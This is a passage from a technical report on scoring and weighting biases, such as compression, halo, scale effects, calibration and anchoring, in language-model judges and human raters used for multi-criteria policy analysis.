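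Zhang and colleagues tested two explanations for this pattern. The first was that the prompt didn't make clear enough to GPT-5 what each score meant, so they added 30 scored drawings, five for each score. The share of perfect drawings that got a 5 rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of the worst drawings that got a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. The second explanation was that medical language made GPT-5's scoring cautious. Removing that language made the scores less accurate, and the pattern remained.

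They conclude that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but is reluctant to give extreme scores. This fits the low end, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 drawings that deserved it and to only 2 that deserved a 1. It fits the high end less well, where GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 that deserved a 5. If GPT-5 could tell them apart and were only reluctant to give 5s, most of its few 5s would have gone to the best drawings. Without examples, GPT-5 apparently could not tell a 4 from a 5, so stretching its scores would not have helped.

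The effect across the whole scale was also small. Zhang and colleagues plotted GPT-5's average score against the correct score, and the slope was 0.05 lower than for the best specially trained image model. A slope difference of 0.05 between two criteria would not reverse the ranking of Options A and B, which requires a difference of about 0.06. The effect does more harm to decisions that depend on the ends of the scale, such as identifying the most impaired patients.

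In a multi-criteria analysis, what matters most is whether c differs between criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example from 90 chatbot replies that people had rated for several qualities. For complexity, people put 10 replies at the fourth of five levels, but the three language models and the decision model Jev, which answered in two formats, never used the top two levels in 450 ratings. The same models came closest to the human ratings on verbosity. A total that added the two scores would therefore probably give complexity less influence than its weight suggests. None of the studies here measures c for the criteria of a policy choice, such as fairness or cost.

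Some of the compression may arise when the judge turns its assessment into a number. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Haldar, Cho and colleagues recorded the internal activity of two models as they rated news summaries, then trained simple predictors to estimate expert ratings from that activity. For coherence, Gemma 3's scores had an agreement of 0.50 with the expert ratings, and the predictor's estimates had 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The predictors had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from 1,280 expert ratings and could correct for the judge's severity.

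The way researchers read out a score can also compress it. Haldar and colleagues used a common method that averages the scores from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, and rounds the result. If a model gives 45% to a 5, 35% to a 4 and 20% to a 3, the average is 4.25, which rounds to 4 even though the model's most likely answer was 5.

### Halo

Halo makes the scores on different criteria more alike than they should be. Suppose a judge replaces each score with a mixture of the true score and an overall impression, with a share h for the impression. If the impression is itself a weighted sum of the true scores, with weights uⱼ, the total becomes

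V′(a) = Σⱼ [(1 − h)wⱼ + huⱼ] vⱼ(a)

The effective weights therefore mix the official weights with the judge's own. If the department gives cost-effectiveness a weight of 0.55, A beats B by 62 to 59.9. But suppose the judge's overall impression gives cost-effectiveness a weight of 0.3 and makes up half of each score. The effective weight then falls to 0.425, and B wins by 62.65 to 57.

Similar scores across criteria can also reflect real quality, since a good writer usually does well on both grammar and structure. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, asked models for only an overall score on language learners' work and found that it sometimes correlated with human sub-scores better than the models' own sub-scores did. A high correlation with human sub-scores is therefore weak evidence that a judge can distinguish the criteria.

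Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between a judge's sub-scores after removing the effects of essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each criterion. On the Portuguese essays, this correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. An initial comparison with human raters on other essays suggested that the model judges showed at least as much halo as people. When models and people rated the same essays on the same criteria, however, the models showed less. The median model's correlation was 0.19 on one essay set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on another, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The human correlations were much lower when Sunkavalli analysed the human raters alone, so the measure depends heavily on which other raters are included, and it is still unknown whether models show more halo than people.

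Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt reduces the problem. In a test with six of the cheaper judges, it cut the median remaining correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six. Haldar and colleagues also used separate prompts and found that each of their four criteria had its own pattern of internal activity. Separate prompts require more requests, but scoring Bina and colleagues' 13 policies on 11 criteria needed only 143.

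### Changing the response scale

The numbers on a scale affect people's answers even when the verbal labels stay the same. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) cites a 1991 experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. People apparently took the negative numbers to mean the opposite of a quality rather than its absence.

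Jo and colleagues had five language models rate 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. The models used 16 scales that differed in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether they allowed decimals, and in whether they included negative numbers. The researchers converted all the answers to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one of these features. Changing one feature moved the score by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale, for instance from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

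Rounding explains some of the shift. A 3-point scale without decimals allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, so if scores are evenly spread, rounding alone moves them by 0.125 on average. The observed shift between 3-point scales with and without decimals was 0.146. But on 21-point scales, rounding should account for only about 0.013, and the observed shift was 0.078. Some of the remainder may be the ordinary variation between a model's answers when it rates the same text twice on the same scale, which the measure does not subtract.

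Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. On scales that allowed decimals and had 0 in the middle, the models rated about half of the comments as highly toxic. On scales without negative numbers, they rated 12% to 22% that way. The models seem to have read 0 as "not toxic" even when the prompt put that label at the negative end. Criteria such as cost or risk also run from none to a lot, so a scale that starts at 0 is safer for them.

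A detailed rubric that broke each quality into parts and described the evidence for low and high scores hardly changed sensitivity to the scale. More reasoning reduced the average shift by at most 0.016. An analyst should therefore use one type of scale for all criteria, then repeat the scoring on another to see whether the ranking changes.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, made a more drastic change by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst level. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a 1 where it had given a 5. They subtracted the reversed scores from 6 and counted how often the results matched the original scores. They also reran the original prompt to measure how often the judge repeated its own scores when nothing had changed.

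This comparison matters because some judges' scores vary more than others' even when nothing changes. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score after reversal 81% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 82% of the time. But when nothing changed, Gemma repeated its own scores 98% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 4. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, though chance could explain some of these drops.

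For six of the seven judges, reversal affected scores for factual consistency less than scores for coherence or relevance. A judge can check consistency against the original article, whereas coherence requires an overall impression. If the same holds for policies, scores for a criterion such as fairness may depend more on the scale than scores for one that the judge can check against figures.

Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the original and converted scores. This brought the scores for individual texts closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by a small amount. Some of the gain may come from averaging two answers. In theory, the method removes a preference for high or low numbers but not compression. If a judge adds b to every number it gives, the original score is b too high and the converted score is b too low, so the errors cancel. Suppose the judge instead multiplies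 every score's distance from some fixed number by c, where c is less than 1. If the undistorted score is v and the middle of the scale is m, the average is m + c(v − m), so the differences between options are as compressed as before.

Smaller and older models have also favoured particular numbers. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had models rate summaries on five-point scales running from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. Qwen2.5 14B's coherence ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.47 on the 1 to 5 scale but only 0.31 on the 2 to 6 scale.

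Fujinuma's correction, contrastive decoding, uses a small model from the same family that shares the preference for certain numbers but is worse at judging. For each possible score, the method calculates

log p(large model) − λ log p(small model)

where p is the probability that a model gives to that score and λ sets the strength of the correction. It then chooses the score with the highest result. A number that both models favour out of habit loses its advantage, while a number that only the large model favours keeps it. Averaged over the four scales, the correlation for Qwen2.5 14B rose from 0.39 to 0.44. The choice of the second model matters, because one that judges fairly well cancels good judgments too. On the scale from 1 to 5, using a 7B model instead of a 3B model cut the correlation from 0.47 to 0.28. The method also requires access to the models' probabilities.

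The layout of the prompt also affects scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found that 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark changed when the rubric listed the levels from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18%. Some of these changes may again be ordinary variation between runs.

### Calibration with human-scored examples

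If people have scored some of the same items as the judge, an analyst can use the differences to correct the judge's other scores. Sunkavalli tested this on the Portuguese essays. Without correction, the judges' root-mean-square error was 191 points out of 1,000. Subtracting each judge's average error reduced it to 167 points with 10 human-marked essays and to 160 with 100. A straight-line correction, which also adjusts the spread of the scores, reduced it to 154 with 100 essays. Matching the whole distribution of the judge's marks to the human distribution did worse, with an error of 178.

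Sunkavalli attributes the poor result to overfitting, meaning that the correction followed chance features of the 100 essays, but a simple calculation predicts it even without overfitting. Suppose the human marks have a standard deviation σ and a correlation r with the judge's marks. The best straight-line prediction has a typical error of σ√(1 − r²), while scores with the same average and spread as the human marks have a typical error of σ√(2(1 − r)). In this study, σ was about 180 points and r averaged about 0.515, which gives errors of 154 and 177 points, almost exactly the published figures.

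With a correlation of 0.515, the best predictions have only about half the spread of the human marks, so the most accurate correction compresses the scores. Matching the human spread makes the scores look more like human ones, but part of that spread is noise.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends making scores from different judges comparable by matching each judge's average and spread to those of human scores on a fixed set of 32 examples. This does not restore the weights in a multi-criteria analysis. After matching, a 10-point difference between two options in the human scores corresponds to an average difference of only 10r points in the judge's scores, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If r is 0.7 for cost-effectiveness and 0.4 for fairness, fairness still loses more than 40% of its influence relative to cost-effectiveness.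 Using the best straight-line predictions of the human scores instead changes the factor to r², so fairness loses about two thirds. That loss is justified if the aim is the highest expected total, but the decision-makers should know about it.

More flexible corrections need more examples. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a straight-line correction with one that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. With 100 human-scored examples, the straight-line correction reproduced the human distribution better and was equally accurate on individual items. With 1,500, the flexible correction was better on every measure.

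Correcting scores can also compress them. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the judges were stricter than doctors, so the researchers raised the judges' scores with a curve fitted to 330 human scores. Because the maximum was still 5, the corrected scores were closer together near the top.

Subtracting a judge's average error can still leave many essays on the wrong side of a pass mark. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 points and looked at Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges. Before correction, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Nova Lite. Subtracting the average error, estimated from 100 essays, reduced this to 10%. But another 16% now passed despite a failing human score, so the judge was still wrong about 26% of the essays.

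Human scores are also an imperfect standard. If the people who provide the examples avoid the ends of the scale, a judge calibrated to their scores will too. Severity and compression can differ between criteria, so each criterion needs its own examples. With 30 examples for each of 11 criteria, people would have to provide 330 scores, while scoring all 13 of Bina and colleagues' policies by hand would take only 143. Calibration saves human work only when the same judge and criteria will be used for many more than 13 options.

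## Anchoring on a starting number

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number seen or used first. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with a 2007 experiment in which McElroy and Dowd asked people to estimate the length of the Mississippi, which is about 2,300 miles. People who had first seen the figure "more than 200 miles" guessed about 700 miles on average, and people who had seen "less than 20,000 miles" guessed about 10,000. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who introduced the idea in 1974, proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust towards a plausible answer, but stop too soon.

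Even an obviously meaningless number can influence a judgment. In another experiment, the roll of a die influenced the sentences that legal professionals chose. In a multi-criteria analysis, the weighting method often supplies a starting number without anyone having to suggest one.

### Starting numbers built into the weighting methods

SMART starts by giving the least important criterion, say, 10 points, while swing weighting starts by giving the most valuable improvement 100. Suppose someone's real priorities are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, but each rating moves only 80% of the way from the starting number to the right answer. With SMART, this person answers 34, 18 and 10 instead of 40, 20 and 10. With swing weighting, the answers are 100, 60 and 40 instead of 100, 50 and 25.

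| | Most important | Middle | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real priorities | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| SMART | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Swing weighting | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Both methods make the weights too equal, although they start from opposite ends. Rezaei found this pattern in people in 2021, using a task with known correct weights. In a later study, Rezaei and colleagues found that the best-worst method, which uses two reference criteria, gave less equal weights than either of them. A general bias towards equal weights would have the same effect as anchoring, so near-equal weights alone do not prove anchoring.

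The tradeoff procedure has a less obvious starting point, which comes from the reference criterion. This is usually the most important criterion, and the person adjusts it in every comparison. Sun and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference changes the weights. They recruited 440 people in six European countries and analysed 336 responses after removing incomplete or unusable ones. Participants imagined choosing a flat with a monthly rent of €600 to €1,500, a commute of 5 to 15 km and a shopping centre 100 to 500 metres away.

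Suppose someone choosing a flat ranks rent first, the commute second and the shops third. Using rent as the reference, they compare a flat with the highest rent and the shortest commute to one with the longest commute, and say what rent would make the second flat equally good. If they start at €1,500 and lower it too little, they accept a small saving in exchange for the longest commute instead of the shortest, so the commute gets too little weight.

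With the shops as the reference, the person says how short the commute must be to match the benefit of having shops 100 metres away instead of 500. Someone who starts at 15 km and shortens it too little treats a small cut in the commute as equal to the whole improvement in the shops, so the same mistake now gives the commute too much weight.

Sun and colleagues predicted that using the most important criterion as the reference would lower the weight of the middle criterion and raise the other two, and that using the least important would do the reverse. They also predicted that combining both sets of answers, as the tradeoff version of the best-worst method does, would reduce the bias. The average weights were as follows, with the criteria sorted by each person's own ranking.

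| Criterion | Most important as reference | Least important as reference | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The first two predictions held. Changing the reference raised the middle criterion's weight by about a fifth on average, and for one participant it changed that weight by 0.66. The top criterion's weight differed by only 0.04. But in the example of Options A and B, changing the weight on cost-effectiveness by 0.04 moves the gap between them by 2.5 points, which is more than B's 1-point lead.

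One participant's answers show where the inconsistency comes from. They gave the commute 42% of the weight of rent, and the shops half the weight of the commute. These answers imply that the shops have 21% of the weight of rent, but the participant gave 25% when comparing the two directly.

Sun and colleagues also used each person's weights to rank sets of five simulated flats, none of which was better than another on every criterion. The rankings from the two references had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.69, so about 1.5 of the ten pairs in each set swapped order on average.

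These results clearly show that the reference criterion matters. They are weaker evidence that people stopped adjusting too soon, because the experiment did not vary their starting level. Asking some participants to start at €600 and work upwards would test that directly.

The evidence for combining the references is weaker still. The combined weights lie between the other two sets, but this was almost certain because they come from the same three answers. With three criteria, the combined weight of the least important criterion also equals its weight in the second column, whatever people answer. Combining opposing anchors is sensible if the two errors are about equally large, but the experiment cannot show that the result is closer to what participants really wanted. Combining also requires more comparisons, 17 instead of 9 for ten criteria.

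Scoring can also involve a starting number. To find the price that scores 50, for example, an analyst may suggest a price and let the buyer adjust it. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, examines this step and notes that direct rating can also rely on starting points from the analyst. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, the analyst's starting point shifted people's answers. Omitting the starting point or adding an opposing one reduced the bias.

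### The anchoring index

The anchoring index measures how far answers move when the anchor moves. If people answer y_L after a low anchor x_L, and y_H after a high anchor x_H, the index is

I = (y_H − y_L) / (x_H − x_L)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. In the Mississippi experiment, the anchors were 19,800 miles apart and the answers about 9,300, so the index was 0.47. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people.

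Suppose a department asks a model for the weight on cost-effectiveness, and the model answers 0.50 when the prompt contains no number. If the department first asks whether the weight should be above or below 0.6, the model answers 0.53. If it uses 0.4 instead, the model answers 0.47. The two answers differ by 0.06 and the two starting numbers by 0.2, so the index is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3, at the low end of the human range. Option A wins by 0.9 points with a weight of 0.53, and Option B wins by 2.9 points with a weight of 0.47.

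A more extreme suggestion needs less anchoring to change the decision. If the pull is proportional to the distance from the anchor, a suggestion of 0.6 reverses the choice when the index is above 0.16, and a suggestion of 0.9 when it is above 0.04.

### When a judge should use the earlier number

A high index is an error only if the number is irrelevant. Suppose a judge's own estimate of a policy's cost has an error variance of τ², and an earlier, independent estimate has an error variance of ρ². The best combined estimate gives the earlier one a share of

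τ² / (τ² + ρ²)

If the starting number and the judge's own estimate are equally reliable, a good judge would weight them equally and have an anchoring index of 0.5. If the starting number is random, the correct index is 0. The same observed index can therefore reflect good judgment or bias, depending on where the starting number came from.

Weights complicate this further, because one person's weight for fairness is not evidence about another person's priorities. An earlier answer from the same official, or from the public the official represents, may be useful evidence. In Boresta and colleagues' outpatient clinic experiment, agents with different roles gave more similar scores after they saw one another's. If each agent was supposed to represent its own role, the other agents' scores were little evidence of what someone in that role should want.

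ChatGPT gave Deniz weights within 0.02 of the example weights in the prompt, a result that is also hard to interpret. The model may have anchored on the example, or it may have treated it as the expected answer. Repeating the prompt with different example weights would at least let someone calculate an anchoring index.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated the two kinds of anchor by giving models identical numbers labeled as coming from either a random-number generator or a "reliable reference source". A good judge should ignore the random number but use the reference number unless it already knows the answer. The models did not respond to the labels uniformly.

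### Anchoring in language models

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured anchoring in six small, older open models. Its five questions followed Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The new versions asked about other groups, such as South American or French-speaking countries. Each question appeared with the anchors 10 and 65, and again with another pair 55 points apart.

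Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100% and took the average, rather than collecting written answers. This avoids random variation between replies. The higher anchor raised the average in 58 of the 60 comparisons. Averaging the ten shifts for each model gives the following results.

| Model | Average shift in percentage points | Anchoring index |
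|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | 0.41 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 0.19 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 0.13 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 0.10 |

In the original experiment, people's median answers were 25% and 45%, which gives an index of 0.36. Valencia-Clavijo compares this 20-point difference with one of about 7 points for the models, using medians and only the anchors 10 and 65. The mean over the same comparisons is 14 points, so the gap between models and people depends a good deal on the choice of statistic. The models and the people also answered different questions.

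Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to the probabilities of the answers. This measure often didn't match the answers the models gave. For example, GPT-Neo's estimates always rose with the higher anchor, but the anchor's measured contribution usually fell. The measure averages over all 101 possible answers, so it shows whether the anchor made answers more likely overall, but gives little indication of whether it favoured high answers over low ones.

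Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the effect inside four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine answer choices, including the correct answer and both anchors. Before each question, the prompt mentioned a number from a slot machine. A control version replaced the number with a string of Xs.

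All four models' answers shifted towards both anchors. The shifts imply an anchoring index of roughly 0.34 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 and 0.25 for the base version, but only 0.08 to 0.09 for the two versions of Llama 3.1.

The researchers then looked for the internal connections that carried the effect, ranking them by their estimated influence on whether the model favoured the correct answer or the anchor. To check the ranking, they kept the top connections as they were in the control version, set everything else to its state in the anchored version, and measured how much of the control behaviour returned. Over circuits of different sizes, the best method for ranking connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is the best possible score. The equivalent method for whole components, such as attention heads, scored 0.60 to 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend more on particular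 routes through the network than on a few "biased" parts.

Low and high anchors affected answers through similar sets of connections. About two thirds of the top 5% were the same for both, and a set found with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. A correction aimed at these connections might therefore reduce the pull in both directions, although Owusu and colleagues did not test one.

Such a correction would need checking after each round of training. For low anchors in the base version of Qwen, the top 5% of connections restored 92% of the control behaviour, but only 29% when the connections were chosen using the ranking from the instruction-tuned version.

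### Asking for several estimates

People can make better estimates by averaging several guesses, so Jhang tested whether this also helps models. The anchoring test had 50 factual questions, with anchors at two thirds and one and a half times the true value (200 and 450 for a true value of 300). Models gave either one estimate or five, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. Because the quantities differed greatly in size, Jhang calculated the index from the logarithms of the answers and anchors.

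With random anchors and a single estimate, Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95. Its answer after the high anchor was typically about 2.15 times its answer after the low one, and the high anchor itself was 2.25 times the low one. Asking for five estimates cut Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. All five estimates come from one reply to a prompt that contains the anchor, so there is no particular reason for their errors to cancel.

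A later experiment tested the effect of asking for several estimates separately from the effect of also asking for weights. These weights express confidence in each estimate, unlike the weights on criteria in a multi-criteria analysis. Four models, including Qwen3-8B, answered probability problems without anchors. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points with one estimate, 7.8 with several unweighted estimates and 10.5 when the prompt also asked for weights.

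Asking for weights must have changed the estimates themselves, because the error was almost unchanged when Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same estimates. Asking for the arithmetic step by step reduced the error to 0.8 points. This works only when the answer can be calculated, so it would not help with the weights on criteria.

### Do larger and reasoning models anchor less?

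According to Jhang's review, earlier studies had mixed results on whether more capable models anchor less. Huang and colleagues compared 11 models and found less anchoring in larger models and in those that reason before they answer. Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models in price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models still anchored, even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the number.

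Jhang's own results seem to support the more optimistic view. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices for random anchors, as did gpt-oss-120b with a single estimate, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B followed the anchors almost completely. But size does not fully explain the differences. Llama-2-7B was the largest of Valencia-Clavijo's six models and had the second-highest index, and the models Owusu and colleagues tested differed greatly in anchoring although they were almost the same size.

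Knowledge may explain much of the disagreement. A model that can recall the height of Mount Everest does not need an anchor to estimate it. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the questions that Jhang excluded their anchoring results from the main tests. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that confident models resist anchors and unconfident models remain susceptible, whether or not their answers are right.

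A low anchoring index on factual questions is poor evidence that a model will resist anchors when it sets weights. A weight is not a fact that a model can recall, so a model that ignores anchors on geography questions may still follow a suggested weight. A fairer comparison between large and small models would use questions about which they are equally unsure.

### How much the result depends on the test

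Vaccaro calculated 2,430 anchoring indices, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The indices ranged from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro used them to show how easily a researcher could choose results that supported human-like anchoring in three different model families, or none at all.

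Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about how strongly models anchor. Some of the spread may also be noise, which the index magnifies when the anchors are close together. If a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and it gives one answer after each anchor, the index has a standard deviation of 0.71 when the anchors are 10 points apart, but only 0.13 when they are 55 apart. With the 10-point gap, negative values and values above 1 will occur by chance even if the true index is 0.3.

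The number of answer options also affects how much anchoring a test detects. The instruction-tuned Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of Owusu and colleagues' questions when it had nine options, but on only 2% when it had two. A researcher who tested only two options might have concluded that this model does not anchor.

Vaccaro recommends that researchers publish their models, prompts and analysis before they collect data. Jhang did this for the main anchoring tests. A department can do the practical equivalent by testing anchoring with the model, prompt and response scale it plans to use, because an anchoring index from a different setup may be of little use.

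### Recognising famous experiments and imitating people

A model's training data may include the wheel of fortune experiment and its results, so Valencia-Clavijo left the original question about African countries out of the totals. On that question, Gemma-2B's answers averaged 26% and 52%, fairly close to the human medians of 25% and 45%. Gemma apparently had little information about the answer and followed the anchors rather than repeating memorized results, since the same anchors produced averages of 23% and 52% for South American countries, which make up only about 6% of the UN. Llama-2-7B's averages on the African question were 0.1% and 63%, far from the human medians.

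New questions prevent a model from repeating published results, but it can still imitate people in general. Models learn from text that contains prices, forecasts and ratings distorted by anchoring, and a model that predicts such text well will reproduce some of the distortion.

Anchoring could also arise without human bias, because numbers in the same passage are usually related, so letting one number influence the next helps a model predict text. Both explanations imply that anchoring should appear before any training to follow instructions, and it did in GPT-2 and the base versions of Qwen and Llama.

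Comparing prompts would help separate the explanations. If models anchor because they imitate people, the effect should be stronger when the prompt asks for a human-like answer, which is one of the conditions in Vaccaro's design. This matters for weighting because prompts often ask a model to answer as an official or an expert, which may also lead it to copy that person's mistakes.

### Removing the number or using opposing ones

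The simplest remedy is to leave out numbers the model does not need. Lou and Sun's results suggest that telling a model to ignore an anchor is a poor substitute. A model's own earlier answers can also act as anchors, which is another reason to score each option in a separate prompt. Valencia-Clavijo cites work by Stureborg and colleagues, who found that when a model rated several qualities of a text, its earlier ratings influenced later ones. This influence could also add to the halo effect.

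If the method needs a starting number, an analyst can use a low one and a high one in separate conversations and average the answers. This does not always remove the bias. If w is the weight without an anchor and the pull is proportional to distance, the average is

(1 − I)w + I(x_L + x_H)/2

The average of the two answers equals w only if the anchors are equally far above and below w. Suppose w is 0.3, the index is 0.3 and the anchors are 0.2 and 0.8. The average is then 0.36, because the midpoint of the anchors is 0.5. The analyst can calculate the index from the two answers and solve the formula for w, but only if the pull is proportional to the anchor's distance from w.

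The model experiments described here used factual and other estimation questions, so they do not show whether SMART, swing weighting and best-worst questions give different weights when one model answers all three about the same problem. A suitable test would have at least four criteria, because with three the algebra fixes one of the combined best-worst weights. It would state the worst and best levels of each criterion and use a new conversation for each method. It would also repeat each method many times, with the criteria in random order.

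Some of the problems should have known weights. For example, the researcher could choose fixed weights for an invented client, use them to calculate forty choices, list those choices in the prompt, and ask the model to answer on the client's behalf. If models behave like Rezaei's participants, SMART and swing weighting will give weights that are too equal, and the best-worst method will give weights closer to the client's.

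To separate anchoring from a general pull towards equality, the researcher could add a number to the swing questions, asking in some prompts whether the second most valuable improvement deserves more or less than 90 points, and in others whether it deserves more or less than 20. Anchoring would make the average answer higher after 90, whereas a pull towards equality alone would leave it the same in both cases.

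## Splitting a criterion into parts

A bias towards equal weights does the most harm when the same concerns can be listed in more than one way. If every item gets about the same weight, whoever writes the list largely decides the result. For example, fairness gets about half the weight when it is one of two criteria, but about two thirds when it is split into fairness between regions and fairness between income groups.

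### Experiments on people

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight criteria that belonged to three broad objectives. The lists had three to six criteria, so the longer ones could describe some objectives in more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed objectives. The effect appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker with methods that infer weights from overall judgments than with methods that ask about each criterion. The researchers attributed it to a concern coming to mind more easily once the list spells it out.

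*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews five later studies of splitting, all of which found that split and unsplit criteria got different weights. Some participants showed the bias even after researchers had told them to avoid it. In one study, some students treated the task as an arithmetic problem and tried to minimize the bias, so laboratory results may understate it.

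Pöyhönen and colleagues (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting a criterion can lower its weight as well as raise it, and can change the order of the criteria. They suggest that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank the items, and only partly how much more one item matters than another. The analyst then divides the answers by their sum, so this way of answering changes the weights when a criterion is split.

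Splitting a criterion can raise or lower its total weight, as an invented example shows. Suppose two people both have real weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 for three criteria, and the list splits the first criterion into two parts worth 0.2 each. Those parts are now the two least important items. One person gives 100 points to the top item and 10 fewer at each step down the ranking, which puts the combined weight of the two parts above 0.4. The other also starts at 100 but cuts the points by half at each step, which puts it below 0.4.

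| How the person gives points | First criterion, unsplit | First criterion, total of both halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fewer at each step | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Half as many at each step | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The first person gives every rank nearly the same weight, so the two halves of a split criterion together get nearly twice the weight of the whole. The second gives low ranks very little weight, so the criterion loses most of its weight when its halves fall to the bottom of the ranking. The correct weight is 0.4 in all four cells.

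### Starting from equal weights

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain splitting bias as a form of anchoring in which people start by giving every item the same weight and adjust too little. The simplest version of this idea is

w′ = (1 − k)w + k/n

where w is an item's real weight, w′ is the weight the person states, and n is the number of items on the list. The number k is the share of the adjustment that the person leaves undone. If k is 0, the stated weights are the real ones, and if k is 1, they are all equal.

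Suppose the real weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and k is 0.4. The third criterion gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4/3 = 0.253. If it is split into three equal parts, the list has five items, and each part gets 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4/5 = 0.12.

| Criterion | Real weight | Stated weight, three items | Stated weight, third criterion split |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.433 | 0.380 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.313 | 0.260 |
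| Third | 0.20 | 0.253 | 0.360 |

The third criterion overtakes the second and almost catches the first, although the person's priorities are the same throughout. In general, splitting one of N criteria into m parts raises its total by

k(m − 1)(N − 1) / [N(N + m − 1)]

The criterion's real weight does not appear in this formula, so a trivial criterion gains as much as a vital one. Splitting a criterion into more parts raises its total weight further. As the number of parts grows, the third criterion's total would approach 0.52, and the first criterion's would fall towards 0.30.

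The formula never gives a negative number, so equal starting weights cannot explain cases in which splitting lowered a weight. Another mechanism, such as answers that follow the ranking, must explain those cases. Both mechanisms may operate in the same person.

### Weighting branch by branch

A common protection is to assign weights in stages. The person first weights the main criteria, then divides each criterion's weight among its parts. In the example, the third criterion gets 0.253 in the first stage, and each of its three parts gets a third of that, or 0.084. The total for the parts stays at 0.253 however many there are.

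This works only if the sub-criteria do not influence how participants weight the main criteria in the first stage. Marttunen and colleagues cite projects in which analysts hid the sub-criteria until the main criteria had been weighted. But participants may then interpret a heading such as "environment" differently from one another, or more narrowly than its sub-criteria.

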